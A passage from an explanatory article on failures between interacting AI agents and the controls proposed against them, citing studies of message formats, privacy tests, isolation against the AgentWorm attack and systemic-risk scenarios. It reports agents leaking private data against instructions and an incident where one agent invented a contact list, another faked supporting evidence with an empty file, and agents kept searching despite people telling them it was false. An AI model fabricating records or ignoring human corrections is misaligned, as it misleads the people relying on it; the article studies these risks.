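The institute says its controls "could in principle" address each failure, and leaves firms to weigh the costs. It based the framework on published research and conversations with companies. Those conversations showed that few firms deliberately connect agents with one another. Walmart, for example, uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but the suppliers' negotiators are still people. Researchers therefore have few exchanges like the one about the chairs to study.

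The best evidence concerns controls that one firm can apply alone, and it is mixed:

- **Structured messages.** The institute considers these among the most effective controls, partly because of a study by Barrak of three agents that planned, carried out and criticised a task. All three worked in one system, so the study can't show how well a format prevents misunderstandings between firms.
- **Instructions to protect privacy.** In a test with meeting summaries, models disclosed private information about 40% of the time despite explicit instructions not to. The test dates from 2023 or 2024, so newer models may do better.
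- **Rewording messages.** Having another program paraphrase agents' messages removes many hidden signals, but not all.
- **Isolation.** As the AgentWorm tests showed, restricting an agent's access can stop a particular attack completely.

Using models from different companies, another popular recommendation, failed in at least one public experiment. In 2025 an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet then created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list had existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them that it wasn't real. Mixing models may still help, but this case shows that it can't replace checking whether a file is empty.

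Several firms would have to share controls such as joint testing, cancellation periods and automatic halts, but the framework gives no measurements of how often these would prevent or limit failures between agents. Some of these controls have a long record in stock markets or electronic trade, which is a good reason to try them. But an agent may find a way around a control that works well for conventional programs.

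*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, relied even more on scenarios to look for risks that could affect a large part of society. In one scenario, agents in homes and power companies trade electricity, react to the same prices and destabilise the grid. In another, welfare agencies' agents pass on suspicions about a citizen until the citizen has, in effect, a social score that nobody designed.

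The second scenario builds on SyRI, a real Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. SyRI was used only in poor neighbourhoods, and living in one could raise a person's risk score. But the agents that spread the suspicion in the scenario are hypothetical. Such a scenario can help an agency decide what to test, but it doesn't show how likely the outcome is. A chain of five steps, each with a 50% chance of following from the one before, happens only about 3% of the time.

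Researchers have measured some of the underlying failures more thoroughly than the remedies. A study cited by the Gradient Institute found that profit margins rose by roughly 36% in German petrol markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing software. Darius and colleagues report that in a simulation of shared resources such as fishing grounds, even the best of 15 language models preserved the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. These results show that the problems deserve attention, but not which control would solve them.

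### Better shared rules or better agents

One response to these risks is to govern the environment the agents share. Darius and colleagues argue that safe agents can form an unsafe system, either because they may affect each other in a way nobody anticipated or because something unexpected may pass along a connection the designers knew about. The order for chairs is an example of the second. Both agents followed the normal procedure, and testing either one alone might not have revealed a problem. A platform can also stop a firm that ignores limits from gaining an advantage over competitors that respect them.

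One reason to improve each agent is that early errors tend to persist. In Barrak's study, a bad plan from the first agent was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small share of the errors they received. Better agents can also improve a group's decisions without any change to its rules. In Anthropic's experiments, groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly far more often than groups using other models in the same discussions.

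The two approaches complement each other. Suppose that out of 10,000 orders, 300 go wrong because the two agents understand the terms differently, and another 100 because the buyer's agent misunderstands the buyer's employee. A platform that compares the agents' forms and catches 90% of the first kind leaves 30 + 100 = 130 wrong orders. Without this check, agents that make half as many mistakes of both kinds leave 200. With both improvements, 15 + 50 = 65 remain. The platform's check prevents more errors here because most of them are disagreements between the agents. Better agents would prevent more if most errors came from misunderstood employees.

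Strict rules also have drawbacks. Darius and colleagues describe simulations in which two agents had to collect items but could not communicate. The agents chased each other instead of dividing the area between them, and blocked each other in a narrow passage. A platform that allowed only a few fixed messages might prevent the confusion over cartons but also stop the agents from arranging a split delivery.

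A firm's choice also depends on the tier. On a platform with common rules, checking quantities and totals takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to understand how the agents work. On the open internet, no platform can do this check, so a firm has to rely on the quality of its own agent and on strict limits on what it can buy.
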